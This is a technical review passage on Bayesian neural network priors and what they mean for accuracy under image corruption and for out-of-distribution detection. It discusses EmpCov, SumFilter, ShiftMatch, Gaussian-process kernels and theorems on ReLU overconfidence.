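EmpCov also handles pixels that always match. If the data fix only the sum of two weights at 2, the pairs (1, 1) and (4, −2) fit equally well. With the same $\epsilon$, EmpCov gives the difference direction a prior standard deviation of 0.01, which puts (4, −2) more than 400 standard deviations from the centre. The Bayesian model average then consists almost exclusively of pairs close to (1, 1), the MAP choice.

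For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches that the filter covers, because only the dependences within patches matter there.

### Whether a prior may depend on the inputs

A prior is supposed to express beliefs held before seeing the data, but EmpCov uses the training images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues defend it on the ground that it never uses the labels. A classifier models labels given inputs, so Bayes' rule can take the inputs as known from the start:

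$$p(w\mid X,y)\propto p(w\mid X)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

where $X$ stands for all the training inputs and $y$ for their labels. Each label still counts only once, through the likelihood. The empirical Bayes approach, by contrast, tunes the prior to the labels and then uses them again.

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, showed that EmpCov is equivalent to a standard Gaussian prior on transformed inputs. Ignoring the small $\epsilon$ and the scale, a first-layer signal $x^\top w$ has variance $x^\top\Sigma x$ under EmpCov. Multiplying the image by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ and giving the weights a standard Gaussian prior produces the same variance. EmpCov thus amounts to a preprocessing step that shrinks the components along which the training images hardly vary. Subtracting the average training image also uses the inputs, and few people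 would object to that.

Whether this prior expresses a good belief may depend on the data. In 1986, Zellner proposed the opposite prior, with covariance proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, so that weights are larger where the inputs vary least. Wang and Aitchison suspect that Zellner's prior suits data whose informative features have very different scales, while EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions are probably uninformative. A medical scan with a faint but diagnostic detail would be difficult for EmpCov.

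### Accuracy with EmpCov

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used HMC to sample BNNs with the EmpCov prior. The prior improved accuracy under most kinds of shift for the fully connected network on MNIST and the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest under noise and on images from another source, and the BNNs became competitive with deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10-C, the BNN with EmpCov was also the only BNN variant they tested that consistently matched the ensembles in log-likelihood and calibration error.

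The benefit was narrower for the convolutional network on MNIST. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It hardly changed under the brightness and fog corruptions and fell slightly under the stripe corruption.

The gains under noise support the explanation based on undetermined weights, since only the first layer's prior changed. But they do not test it cleanly, because EmpCov also changes the prior variance in directions that the data do constrain.

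On CIFAR-10-C, the BNN with the EmpCov prior was still less accurate than MAP when the corruption reduced contrast. Lower contrast mostly shrinks the variation already in an image and adds little in new directions, so a narrower prior in the unused directions is unlikely to help much. It is still unclear why the BNN does worse than MAP with these corruptions.

Wang and Aitchison find it disappointing that EmpCov only raised BNNs to the level of deep ensembles, because good performance on corrupted inputs is part of the promise of Bayesian methods. They also note that EmpCov acts only on the input layer, and that some corruptions may be easier to correct in later layers.

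### Changes in average brightness

Brightness and fog reduce accuracy by shifting the outputs of the network's filters. The sum of a filter's weights determines how far its output shifts when every pixel becomes brighter.

The convolutional network's first filters are 5 × 5. With a prior variance of 1/100 for each of the 25 weights, their sum has a prior standard deviation of 0.5. The brightness corruption raises the average intensity by 1.44, which lowers the output of a filter whose weights sum to −0.5 by 0.72 everywhere. ReLU then sets to zero every response that was below 0.72 before the corruption. If the weights summed to −0.05, the output would fall by only 0.07.

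The Laplace prior that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used for this network gives the sum a standard deviation of about 2.9. This may help explain why the BNN with that prior fell to random guessing on brightness and fog. The training data also constrain the sum, so the prior alone doesn't determine the size of the effect.

EmpCov does not fix this problem. Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so overall brightness is probably one of the directions in which patches vary most. EmpCov would then give the sum of the weights a wide prior.

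The SumFilter prior addresses the sum directly. It multiplies the usual Gaussian by a Laplace density that peaks where the weights $w_{ab}$ of a filter sum to zero:

$$p(w)\propto\mathcal{N}(w\mid 0,\alpha^2I)\times\text{Laplace}\Big(\sum_{a,b}w_{ab}\;\Big|\;0,\gamma^2\Big)$$

A filter whose weights sum to exactly zero ignores uniform brightness and responds only to differences between pixels. With the SumFilter prior on its first layer, the convolutional BNN roughly matched or beat MAP on all the MNIST-C corruptions except impulse noise and edges. SumFilter helped a lot on brightness and fog but, unlike EmpCov, did not help under Gaussian noise. In the fully connected network, it helped only on brightness and fog.

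Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues expect SumFilter to work for fewer kinds of shift than EmpCov. It could also reduce accuracy in tasks where overall brightness helps identify the class.

### Other weightings of the principal components

EmpCov belongs to a wider family of priors that follow the principal components of the data but need not use their variances. If the columns of $V$ are the components, ordered from highest variance to lowest, these PCA priors have the form

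$$w\sim\mathcal{N}\big(0,\;\alpha V\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,V^\top+\epsilon I\big)$$

where $s_i$ sets the prior variance for component $i$. EmpCov sets $s_i$ to the variance of the data along the component. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also tried $s_i=\lambda^i$ with different decay rates $\lambda$. For illustration, the fiftieth component gets a factor of 0.005 if $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.61 if $\lambda=0.99$.

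On MNIST-C, fast decay gave better accuracy under Gaussian noise and on images with an added zigzag line, while slow decay was better for translation and fog. The corruptions where fast decay helped were often those that add the most variation along the smallest components. No single decay rate was best for every corruption, so choosing one amounts to guessing which kind will occur.

One reason to use a prior other than EmpCov is that variance is an imperfect guide to relevance. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues imagine digits written on many different wallpapers. If the wallpaper patterns varied much more than the digits, EmpCov would favour large weights for the wallpaper and restrict those for the digits.

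### Misleading features with high variance

Shift-MNIST, where ten pixels reveal the correct digit only in training, is a simple example of this problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent and average log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Fully connected, accuracy | Log-likelihood | Convolutional, accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.7 | −0.527 | 48.6 | −2.206 |
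| Deep ensemble | 88.7 | −0.527 | 73.0 | −1.041 |
| BNN, Gaussian prior | 90.8 | −0.598 | 64.3 | −1.326 |
| BNN, EmpCov prior | 87.0 | −1.146 | 64.4 | −1.450 |

EmpCov did not help in either network. In the fully connected one, it lowered accuracy by four points and reduced the log-likelihood from −0.598 to −1.146, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of the correct digit from 55% to 32%.

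This happens because the ten pixels vary a lot in the training set, so the largest principal components put heavy weight on them. EmpCov therefore allows large weights for the pixels that will mislead the network, and predictions change more when the clue disappears.

The training inputs alone don't reveal which features will stop being reliable, so a prior has to be built with other information. In *Mind the GAP*, Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a small set of examples with group labels, which could record whether an image contains the misleading feature. Their group-aware prior favours weights that generalise well when the proportions of the groups change. They report state-of-the-art results even when they retrained only the last layer of a network that was not robust. The method requires someone to suspect the misleading feature and label examples of it.

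### Correcting the features at test time

The equivalence between EmpCov and a transformation of the inputs led Wang and Aitchison to a method that leaves the prior unchanged. ShiftMatch adjusts the signals inside the network so that a batch of test images has the same statistics as the training images. For a row of features $h$, it computes

$$h\;\mapsto\;(h-m_{\text{test}})\,C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,C_{\text{train}}^{1/2}+m_{\text{train}}$$

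where $m$ is the mean and $C$ the covariance of the features. If a blur halves the variation of some fine pattern, for example, this step doubles it again. In the convolutional networks, it matches the correlations between positions separately for each channel, which is the output of one filter.

The formula changes nothing when applied to the training images, so the posterior stays the same and Wang and Aitchison could reuse the HMC samples of the ResNet-20, which take a lot of computation to produce. They also tried a simpler correction that matches only the mean and variance of each channel. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each correction added at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C.

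| Network | Mean and variance only | ShiftMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Single SGD network | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| HMC | 21.9 | 24.6 |

With ShiftMatch, HMC was about as accurate as the ensemble. The sampled networks could evidently still recognise corrupted objects, since the same weights did well once the features had their usual statistics. This is consistent with undetermined weights having harmed accuracy, since they would inflate a channel's variance under noise, but ShiftMatch would also correct other disturbances of the mean and variance.

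ShiftMatch also beat EmpCov on MNIST-C on average, though it did poorly on translated digits. Correcting only the input images was much less effective than correcting the features in every layer, which supports the criticism that EmpCov acts too early in the network.

The comparison with EmpCov is unequal because ShiftMatch needs a batch of test images with similar corruption. Images from a camera that has drifted out of focus may meet this requirement, but a single unusual photograph does not. When half of each batch was clean, ShiftMatch still improved accuracy, but by less.

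### Priors learned from pretraining

A prior can also come from another task. Networks often start from weights that somebody has already trained on a large dataset, and this pretraining contains information about which weights work well. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, turn that information into a prior in three steps:

1. They take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fit a Gaussian to its weights with SWAG. The covariance matrix records which combinations of weights can vary without much harm to the original task.
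2. They multiply the covariance by a factor, chosen on held-out data from the new task. Without this step the prior would be too sure that the best weights for the old task are also best for the new one.
3. They use the result as the prior for the new task, with an ordinary zero-mean Gaussian for any new layers, and sample the posterior with a mini-batch form of HMC.

One paper argues that learning a prior is entirely principled as long as it doesn't use the same labelled data as the likelihood. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, its prior with a learned covariance gave better accuracy than one with the same mean and equal variance in all directions.

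To test the method under shift, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, which contains 2,000 new photographs of the same classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from their error rates.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 1,000 training images | CIFAR-10.1, 10,000 | CIFAR-10.1, 50,000 | CIFAR-10, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, learned prior | 57.0 | 81.3 | 91.2 | 96.0 |
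| SGD, learned prior | 52.0 | 79.9 | 90.2 | 95.8 |
| SGD from pretrained weights | 48.0 | 78.7 | 89.7 | 95.6 |
| BNN, zero-mean prior | 41.0 | 68.0 | 88.7 | 95.6 |

When trained on all 50,000 images, the four methods are within half a point of one another on ordinary test images, but they differ more under shift. The BNN with the learned prior loses 4.8 points and the one with the zero-mean prior loses 6.9. Part of this difference may reflect what the network learned from ImageNet. Ordinary training from pretrained weights is a fairer comparison in this respect, and the learned prior with Bayesian averaging is 1.5 points ahead of it.

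These results provide little evidence about the failures of accurately sampled BNNs. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did not test corrupted images, and CIFAR-10.1 has no added noise. They also chose the posterior temperature from values between 1 and $10^{-8}$, so their networks may have used very cold posteriors. A learned prior could plausibly help under noise, since ImageNet images constrain many directions that a small dataset does not, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

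*On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025), which adapts networks that predict the forces between atoms, found only two earlier attempts to put existing knowledge into a BNN's prior in this way. It describes the method of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues as impractical for its purpose, because the covariance has to come from the pretraining stage and the large models are already trained. Its own prior is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights, with equal variance in all directions. Weights that the data do not determine then have a sensible average value, but they still vary randomly around it by as much as the prior allows.

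### A prior that depends on the test input

Slavutsky and Blei, whose 2025 method lets the prior depend on the test input, offer one of the few recent priors with results for accuracy under shift. For two classes, each input $x$ contributes a factor to their prior density:

$$p(y=0\mid x,w)\;p(y=1\mid x,w)$$

This product is largest when the network gives both classes a probability of one half. A weight setting that gives 99% to one class at the test input has a factor of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for even odds. The prior therefore favours weights that give less certain predictions at the test input, before any update on the training labels.

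Slavutsky and Blei tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with defocus blur, glass blur or reduced contrast, and on photographs of faces in which a feature such as pale skin or heavy makeup became much more or less common. Their method was the most accurate in all six experiments. EmpCov failed under reduced contrast, but the two studies are not comparable. Slavutsky and Blei included corrupted images in 10% of their 5,000 training examples, so the directions in which the corruption moves an image were not entirely new to the network. They compared their method with three others that base uncertainty on distance from the training data, but not with EmpCov or a deep ensemble.

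## How the prior over functions decides where a network is uncertain

The priors designed for shifted images limit how far random weights can disturb a prediction. Detecting unfamiliar inputs by model disagreement requires almost the opposite, because the functions that fit the training data should give different outputs on those inputs. D'Angelo and Henning argue that exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee this disagreement, starting with a model that contains only two functions.

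Call the functions $g$ and $h$. They differ at every input, and the training labels come from $g$, plus noise, on a bounded range of inputs. If $q$ is the posterior probability of $g$, the variance of the output across the posterior at an input $x$ is

$$q(1-q)\,\big(g(x)-h(x)\big)^2$$

The training data affect this variance only through $q$, which is the same for every input. Suppose that the two functions differ by 1 everywhere and start with even odds, so the variance is 0.25 at every input. If the label noise also has a variance of 0.25, a typical example multiplies the odds in favour of $g$ by $e^2\approx 7.4$. After ten such examples, the odds are about 485 million to one and the variance is about two billionths at every input, however far that input is from the training data.

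This posterior is exact and the model contains the true function, but disagreement does not indicate which inputs are unfamiliar. D'Angelo and Henning argue that detection depends on how the functions vary away from the data, which the function-space prior determines, so a neural network's ability to represent far more functions does not by itself make it a good detector. They also object to testing new approximate inference methods on detection benchmarks, a common practice in that literature. A good score is evidence that an approximation is close to the exact posterior only if the exact posterior itself detects well on that problem.

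### Very wide networks as Gaussian processes

Exact inference is intractable for ordinary networks, so D'Angelo and Henning study infinitely wide ones, whose function-space prior is a Gaussian process (GP). A GP's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Neal derived the correspondence between infinitely wide networks and GPs for one hidden layer in 1996, and two groups extended it to deeper networks in 2018.

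Consider a network with $H$ hidden units and the output

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{H}w_j\,h_j(x)$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the signal of hidden unit $j$. The bias $b$ has prior variance $\sigma_b^2$, and each weight $w_j$ has prior variance $\sigma_w^2/H$. As $H$ grows, the output becomes a sum of many small independent terms, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian. The kernel is the covariance between the outputs at two inputs:

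$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathrm{E}\big[h(x)\,h(x')\big]$$

The average is over the random weights that feed a single hidden unit. For a deeper network, the same calculation repeats layer by layer, starting from $k^0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,x\cdot x'/d$ for inputs with $d$ components. Each activation function gives a different average and therefore a different kernel.

For regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior is also a GP. Its variance at a new input $x_*$ is

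$$v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and the vector $k_*$ holds those between $x_*$ and each training input. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the reduction due to the data. Once the kernel and the noise are fixed, the variance does not depend on the labels. The kernel alone determines how far the effect of each training input extends.

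Classification has no such exact formula, so most of D'Angelo and Henning's experiments treat the classes as numbers and use regression.

### A kernel that measures distance

The RBF (radial basis function) kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\Big)$$

The length scale $l$ controls how quickly the correlation fades. With $l=1$, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single observation at 0, the posterior variance is

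$$v(x)=1-\frac{e^{-x^2}}{1.01}$$

This gives a posterior variance of about 0.01 at 0, 0.64 at 1 and 1.00 at 3. The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the observation lowers it only nearby, which is how a detector should behave.

D'Angelo and Henning compare this with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every training input and adds up the bumps to estimate how common inputs are in each region. With several observations, the posterior variance is

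$$v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

For the RBF kernel, the first term is constant and each $k(x_*,x_i)$ is a bump around a training input, so the variance is roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs.

The variance resembles a density estimate less closely than they suggest. They state that the weights $\beta_i$ are never negative, but with observations at 0 and 1 and the settings above, the observation at 0 has a weight of −0.35 for a test input at 2. The variance also depends little on how many training inputs lie nearby. Ten observations at 0 instead of one would raise the density estimate tenfold, but the variance at 1 falls only from 0.636 to 0.632. The variance under an RBF kernel can therefore indicate whether any training input is nearby, but it gives little indication of whether such inputs are common.

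Distance is a poor measure of how familiar an image is. Raising all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it a distance of 2.8. Turning eight black pixels white moves it about as far, but could close a gap in a stroke and change the digit. The kernel depends only on distance, so its value is about the same for both changes. With $l=1$, a training image at this distance leaves the variance above 0.999, so both changed images seem unfamiliar. With $l=10$, it reduces the variance to about 0.08, so both seem familiar.

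In D'Angelo and Henning's image experiments, some foreign images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were. With a short length scale, the model was uncertain about genuine digits, and with a long one, it failed to flag foreign images as unfamiliar. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that a similarity measure better suited to images might help.

### Why ReLU networks lack this property

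For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k^0(x,x)\,k^0(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

where $\cos\theta=k^0(x,x')/\sqrt{k^0(x,x)\,k^0(x',x')}$. Without biases, $\theta$ is simply the angle between the two inputs. The kernel then depends on this angle and on how long the inputs are as vectors, and not on the distance between them.

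The effect is easiest to see in a network without biases, of any width. If all inputs to a ReLU unit grow by a positive factor $c$, its output grows by $c$ too, and every later layer passes the factor on. Therefore

$$f(cx)=c\,f(x)\qquad\text{for } c>0$$

This holds for every weight setting, so it holds for the whole posterior. The spread of the outputs at $0.1x$ is a tenth of the spread at $x$. At the origin, every such network outputs zero, so the BNN is certain there even without data.

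When the input is a single number, the infinitely wide version has a simple kernel. If the prior is scaled so that its variance at 1 is 1, the kernel is $xx'$ for two inputs of the same sign and 0 for two inputs of opposite sign. The table gives the posterior variance after one observation at 1, with a noise variance of 0.01.

| Input | RBF kernel, length scale 1 | ReLU network without biases |
|---|---|---|
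| −1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 1 (observed) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The ReLU network is more certain at 0, where it has no data, than at the observed point. Its uncertainty grows to the right of that point only because the input gets larger.

Adding biases removes the certainty at the origin, but the prior variance still depends on the size of the input. With $\sigma_b^2=\sigma_w^2=1$ and two-dimensional inputs, the prior variance for one hidden layer is $1.5+\lVert x\rVert^2/4$, which rises from 1.5 at the origin to 26.5 at a distance of 10. D'Angelo and Henning also plotted kernel values of common architectures against the distance between pairs of training points and found no consistent relation. The comparison with density estimation therefore fails for these networks, and D'Angelo and Henning see no other principled reason to expect the networks'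 uncertainty to follow the training data.

### Finite networks and two better-behaved architectures

D'Angelo and Henning tested whether results about infinitely wide networks also hold for finite ones, using 20 training points from two round clusters in the plane. They computed the posterior exactly for the infinitely wide networks and sampled it with five HMC chains for the finite ones. Even at moderate widths, the finite networks had much the same pattern of uncertainty as the infinite ones. The ReLU networks fitted the training data well, but their uncertainty did not follow the shape of the two clusters.

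A second test used 50 points from two concentric rings. A good detector should be uncertain in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. The RBF kernel and networks built from radial units were uncertain in both places, but ReLU networks were not. The problem also appeared when ReLU networks classified the two clusters. Samples from the ReLU posterior agreed in some regions without training data, in both their raw scores and their probabilities.

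Two unusual architectures did better on the clusters. In one, the hidden units apply a cosine instead of ReLU. Its kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\Big(e^{-\sigma_w^2\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2d}+e^{-\sigma_w^2\lVert x+x'\rVert^2/2d-2\sigma_b^2}\Big)$$

The first exponential is an RBF kernel with length scale $\sqrt d/\sigma_w$. The second is negligible unless the inputs are close to the origin or nearly mirror images of each other.

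The other architecture is the RBF network, where each hidden unit responds to inputs near its own centre. The prior scatters these centres around the origin, so there are none far away, and every sampled network outputs little more than its bias there. If the spread of the centres and the width of the units are both 1, the units' contribution to the prior variance falls by 95% between the origin and a distance of 3. The network therefore makes confident predictions for very distant inputs, though a wider scatter of centres moves the problem further out.

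These experiments are small and limited to low-dimensional problems. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) attribute this to limited computing power in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, an earlier version of the argument. Other researchers impose a GP prior on an ordinary architecture, but they must choose the inputs at which to impose it, and *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) reports that this choice strongly affects detection on images.

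The correspondence may also weaken as networks grow. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that measured epistemic uncertainty in BNNs does not change with network size the way theory predicts, and that this affects detection.

### Digits and clothing

SplitMNIST divides the MNIST digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1, and the task is to tell the two digits in a pair apart. D'Angelo and Henning used 1,000 training images per pair and exact inference for an infinitely wide ReLU network. They compared the test digit with the highest uncertainty to the image with the lowest uncertainty from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The network was much more certain about the clothing image. On planes through the space of images, the images with the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

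The two images are extreme cases, chosen from opposite ends of their sets. Despite this error, the detector was good on average. The next table gives accuracy on test digits and the AUROC for detecting the eight other digits and the clothing, averaged over the five pairs, in per cent. For the cosine networks, the length scale is that of the matching RBF kernel.

| Prior | Length scale | Accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
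|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 1 | 99.4 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| Cosine | 2.8 | 99.0 | 89.5 | 97.3 |
| RBF | 5 | 99.5 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Cosine | 8.9 | 99.5 | 88.5 | 98.8 |
| RBF | 10 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.0 |
| Cosine | 28 | 98.9 | 88.0 | 99.3 |
| ReLU | – | 98.9 | 88.4 | 99.5 |

The ReLU prior detected clothing better than all the RBF and cosine priors. For other digits, the differences between priors were small compared with the variation between pairs. Detection of clothing improved steadily as the length scale grew, although the comparison with density estimation holds best when the length scale is short. The RBF kernel's advantage in two dimensions therefore did not carry over to these images.

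Differences in vector length may explain the ReLU result. Clothing pictures generally have more bright pixels than digits, so their vectors are longer, and a ReLU network's uncertainty grows with vector length. If so, darkening the clothing pictures should make them harder to detect as unfamiliar, but the study did not test this.

The theory allows BNNs to be good detectors, but Bayes' rule alone cannot make them so. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) compared five Bayesian detection scores with four scores from ordinary networks, using at most 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The Bayesian scores did better than their ordinary counterparts. A small training set rules out fewer functions, so the posterior keeps more of the prior's variety.

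### Confidence far from the training data

The growth of a ReLU network's outputs with the size of the input has a second consequence, which mathematicians have analysed in more detail. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The proof has three steps:

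1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant.
2. Along the ray $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ growing, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
3. In that region, the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

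The only condition is that no two classes have the same linear part in such a region, and a trained network is very likely to meet it. Hein and colleagues note that rescaling the scores afterwards cannot prevent the problem. They also prove that networks of radial units give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, asked what a Gaussian distribution over the weights changes. For two classes, they approximate the averaged probability by

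$$\mathrm{sigm}\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\pi v(x)/8}}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{sigm}$ is the logistic function, and $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the score across the weight distribution. Far out on a ray, $m$ grows in proportion to the distance and $v$ grows in proportion to the distance squared. The square root grows as fast as the numerator, so the ratio approaches a constant and the confidence stays below 1.

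How far below depends on the weight distribution. If only the last layer has random weights, with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the limit is at most

$$\mathrm{sigm}\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. If the data determine even one combination of weights precisely, this bound can be so close to 1 that it is useless.

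In the constructed example below, the mean score at distance $\delta$ is $0.5\delta$, and the columns differ in how the variance grows. The entries are the percentage confidence in the leading class.

| Distance $\delta$ | Single network | Variance $\delta^2$ | Variance $0.01\,\delta^2$ | Variance $0.01\,\delta^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| 10 | 99.3 | 69 | 98.6 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 69 | 99.96 | 69 |
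| 10,000 | 100 | 69 | 99.97 | 52 |

The guarantee holds in both columns where the variance grows with the square of the distance, but it has little practical use if the confidence levels off at 99.97%. For Gaussian approximations centred on the MAP solution, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a larger prior variance lowers this confidence, down to a limit. A larger prior variance also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs, so it cannot be made arbitrarily large.

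The last column corresponds to a later remedy by the same three researchers. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units. A model with infinitely many units, placed at regular intervals out to infinity, has a variance that grows with the cube of the distance. They add a GP with this property to an already trained BNN. Far from the data, the predicted probabilities then become equal across the classes, for any number of classes.

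This GP has zero variance at the origin and almost none near the training data, which the method assumes lie close to the origin. The data therefore hardly change the GP, and the extra uncertainty comes from the prior alone. In its basic form, the GP also can't raise the uncertainty in a gap between two clusters near the origin, because it depends only on the input's position relative to the origin. A proposed extension also applies the same GP to the network's internal features, so that the uncertainty adapts to the data.

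These theorems have limits as evidence about detection. Both papers on BNNs rely on Gaussian approximations of the posterior and linear approximations of the network. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. The guarantee also doesn't require a Bayesian treatment. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra class to an ordinary network also prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes.

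The results are still compatible with D'Angelo and Henning's. A ReLU network's disagreement increases with distance along each ray, but it can be low near the origin even where there is no training data. Most unfamiliar images are close to the origin.

### Whether good generalisation weakens detection

D'Angelo and Henning make a further claim, that a prior which improves generalisation can make detection worse. Their example is a sine wave observed at 35 points between 0 and 12.5, about two full periods. They compared a GP with the RBF kernel and one with a periodic kernel:

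$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2}{l^2}\sin^2\frac{\pi(x-x')}{p}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the period. The periodic kernel halved the average squared error on test data, from 0.029 to 0.014, and gave the training labels a higher probability. But two inputs exactly one period apart are perfectly correlated, so the uncertainty repeats as well. After one observation at 0 with noise variance 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at 0 and also 0.01 a thousand periods away.

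A PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on a model's expected error that holds with high probability, supports the example. Minimising the bound means minimising the error on the training data plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. A prior concentrated on the right kind of function needs little change to fit the data, which tightens the bound. Detection, however, requires a prior with a wide variety of functions, so that many fit the training data but give different predictions elsewhere.

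Whether the periodic GP fails as a detector depends on what the detector is for. It fails by D'Angelo and Henning's definition of OOD, which covers any input that is improbable in training. But if the function really is periodic, the GP's predictions are correct even a thousand periods from the training data, so a user who wants warnings about bad predictions doesn't need one there. Objects of an unknown class do call for a warning, and a prior could in principle make a network uncertain about them while leaving it confident about blurred images of dogs.

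Even for the sine wave, a GP can avoid the conflict if its kernel is the sum of a periodic kernel and an RBF kernel with a tenth of the periodic kernel's variance. After one observation at 0, the average prediction a thousand periods away is still 90% of the observed value, but the variance there is 0.20, compared with 0.01 at the observation. This GP therefore extends the pattern and is also more uncertain away from the data. If the function is exactly periodic, it is slightly less accurate than with the periodic kernel alone, because its prior includes functions that are not periodic.

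The SplitMNIST results are also mixed. The ReLU prior had lower accuracy than the best RBF prior but detected clothing better, which is consistent with a trade-off between accuracy and detection. However, the RBF prior with a length scale of 5 was at least as accurate as the ReLU prior and detected other digits at least as well. The differences in accuracy are all small.

A later theorem, from *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), concerns detectors trained to give all known classes equal probability on outliers, which are images of other classes collected for this purpose. The theorem gives a lower bound on the error for corrupted images of known classes. The bound rises as the predictions on images of other classes become more even, provided that the network cannot treat these images and the corrupted ones very differently. The paper measures error by the average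 negative log-likelihood, which can get worse without any change in the predicted classes, so the theorem does not directly imply a loss of accuracy.

In experiments, accuracy fell on two of the three datasets. The table compares an ordinary network, a network trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes on outliers, and the proposed method. It gives each one's accuracy on test images with added noise, and the percentage of unfamiliar images it accepted as familiar when the threshold was set at a true positive rate of 95%.

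| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, foreign images missed | ImageNet-200, accuracy | ImageNet-200, foreign images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4 | 42.0 | 74.8 | 58.2 |
| Even probabilities on outliers | 72.6 | 6.6 | 74.8 | 53.6 |
| Separate uncertainties | 88.0 | 5.9 | 75.6 | 49.1 |

Training for even probabilities lowered accuracy under noise by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 10 on CIFAR-100, which the table omits. On ImageNet-200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, the drop was almost zero, but detection also improved much less.

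Their method avoids the loss by separating two kinds of uncertainty. The network's output defines a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (0.9, 0.1) both give the first class an average probability of 90%, but the standard deviation of this probability is 0.03 for the first pair and 0.21 for the second. The method trains the network to increase this spread on outliers without changing the average prediction, so a detector can use the spread while the predicted class stays the same.

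The networks in this study have a single setting of the weights, and they learned from examples of foreign images. Neither is true of a standard BNN, so the study's numbers do not apply to one. The separation still applies, because model disagreement can also rise while the average prediction stays the same. Together with the mixed kernel, this suggests that the periodic example illustrates a drawback of certain narrow priors rather than a general law.

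### The assumptions that detection requires

Recent theory supports D'Angelo and Henning's more basic point that data from known classes alone cannot determine what counts as unfamiliar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no learning algorithm is guaranteed, for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, to approach the best possible detector as its training set grows. Overlap between the two distributions can be enough to break the conditions that learning requires. Detection therefore needs some assumption about the unfamiliar data. In a BNN the function-space prior supplies that assumption, though the prior is usually not chosen for that purpose.

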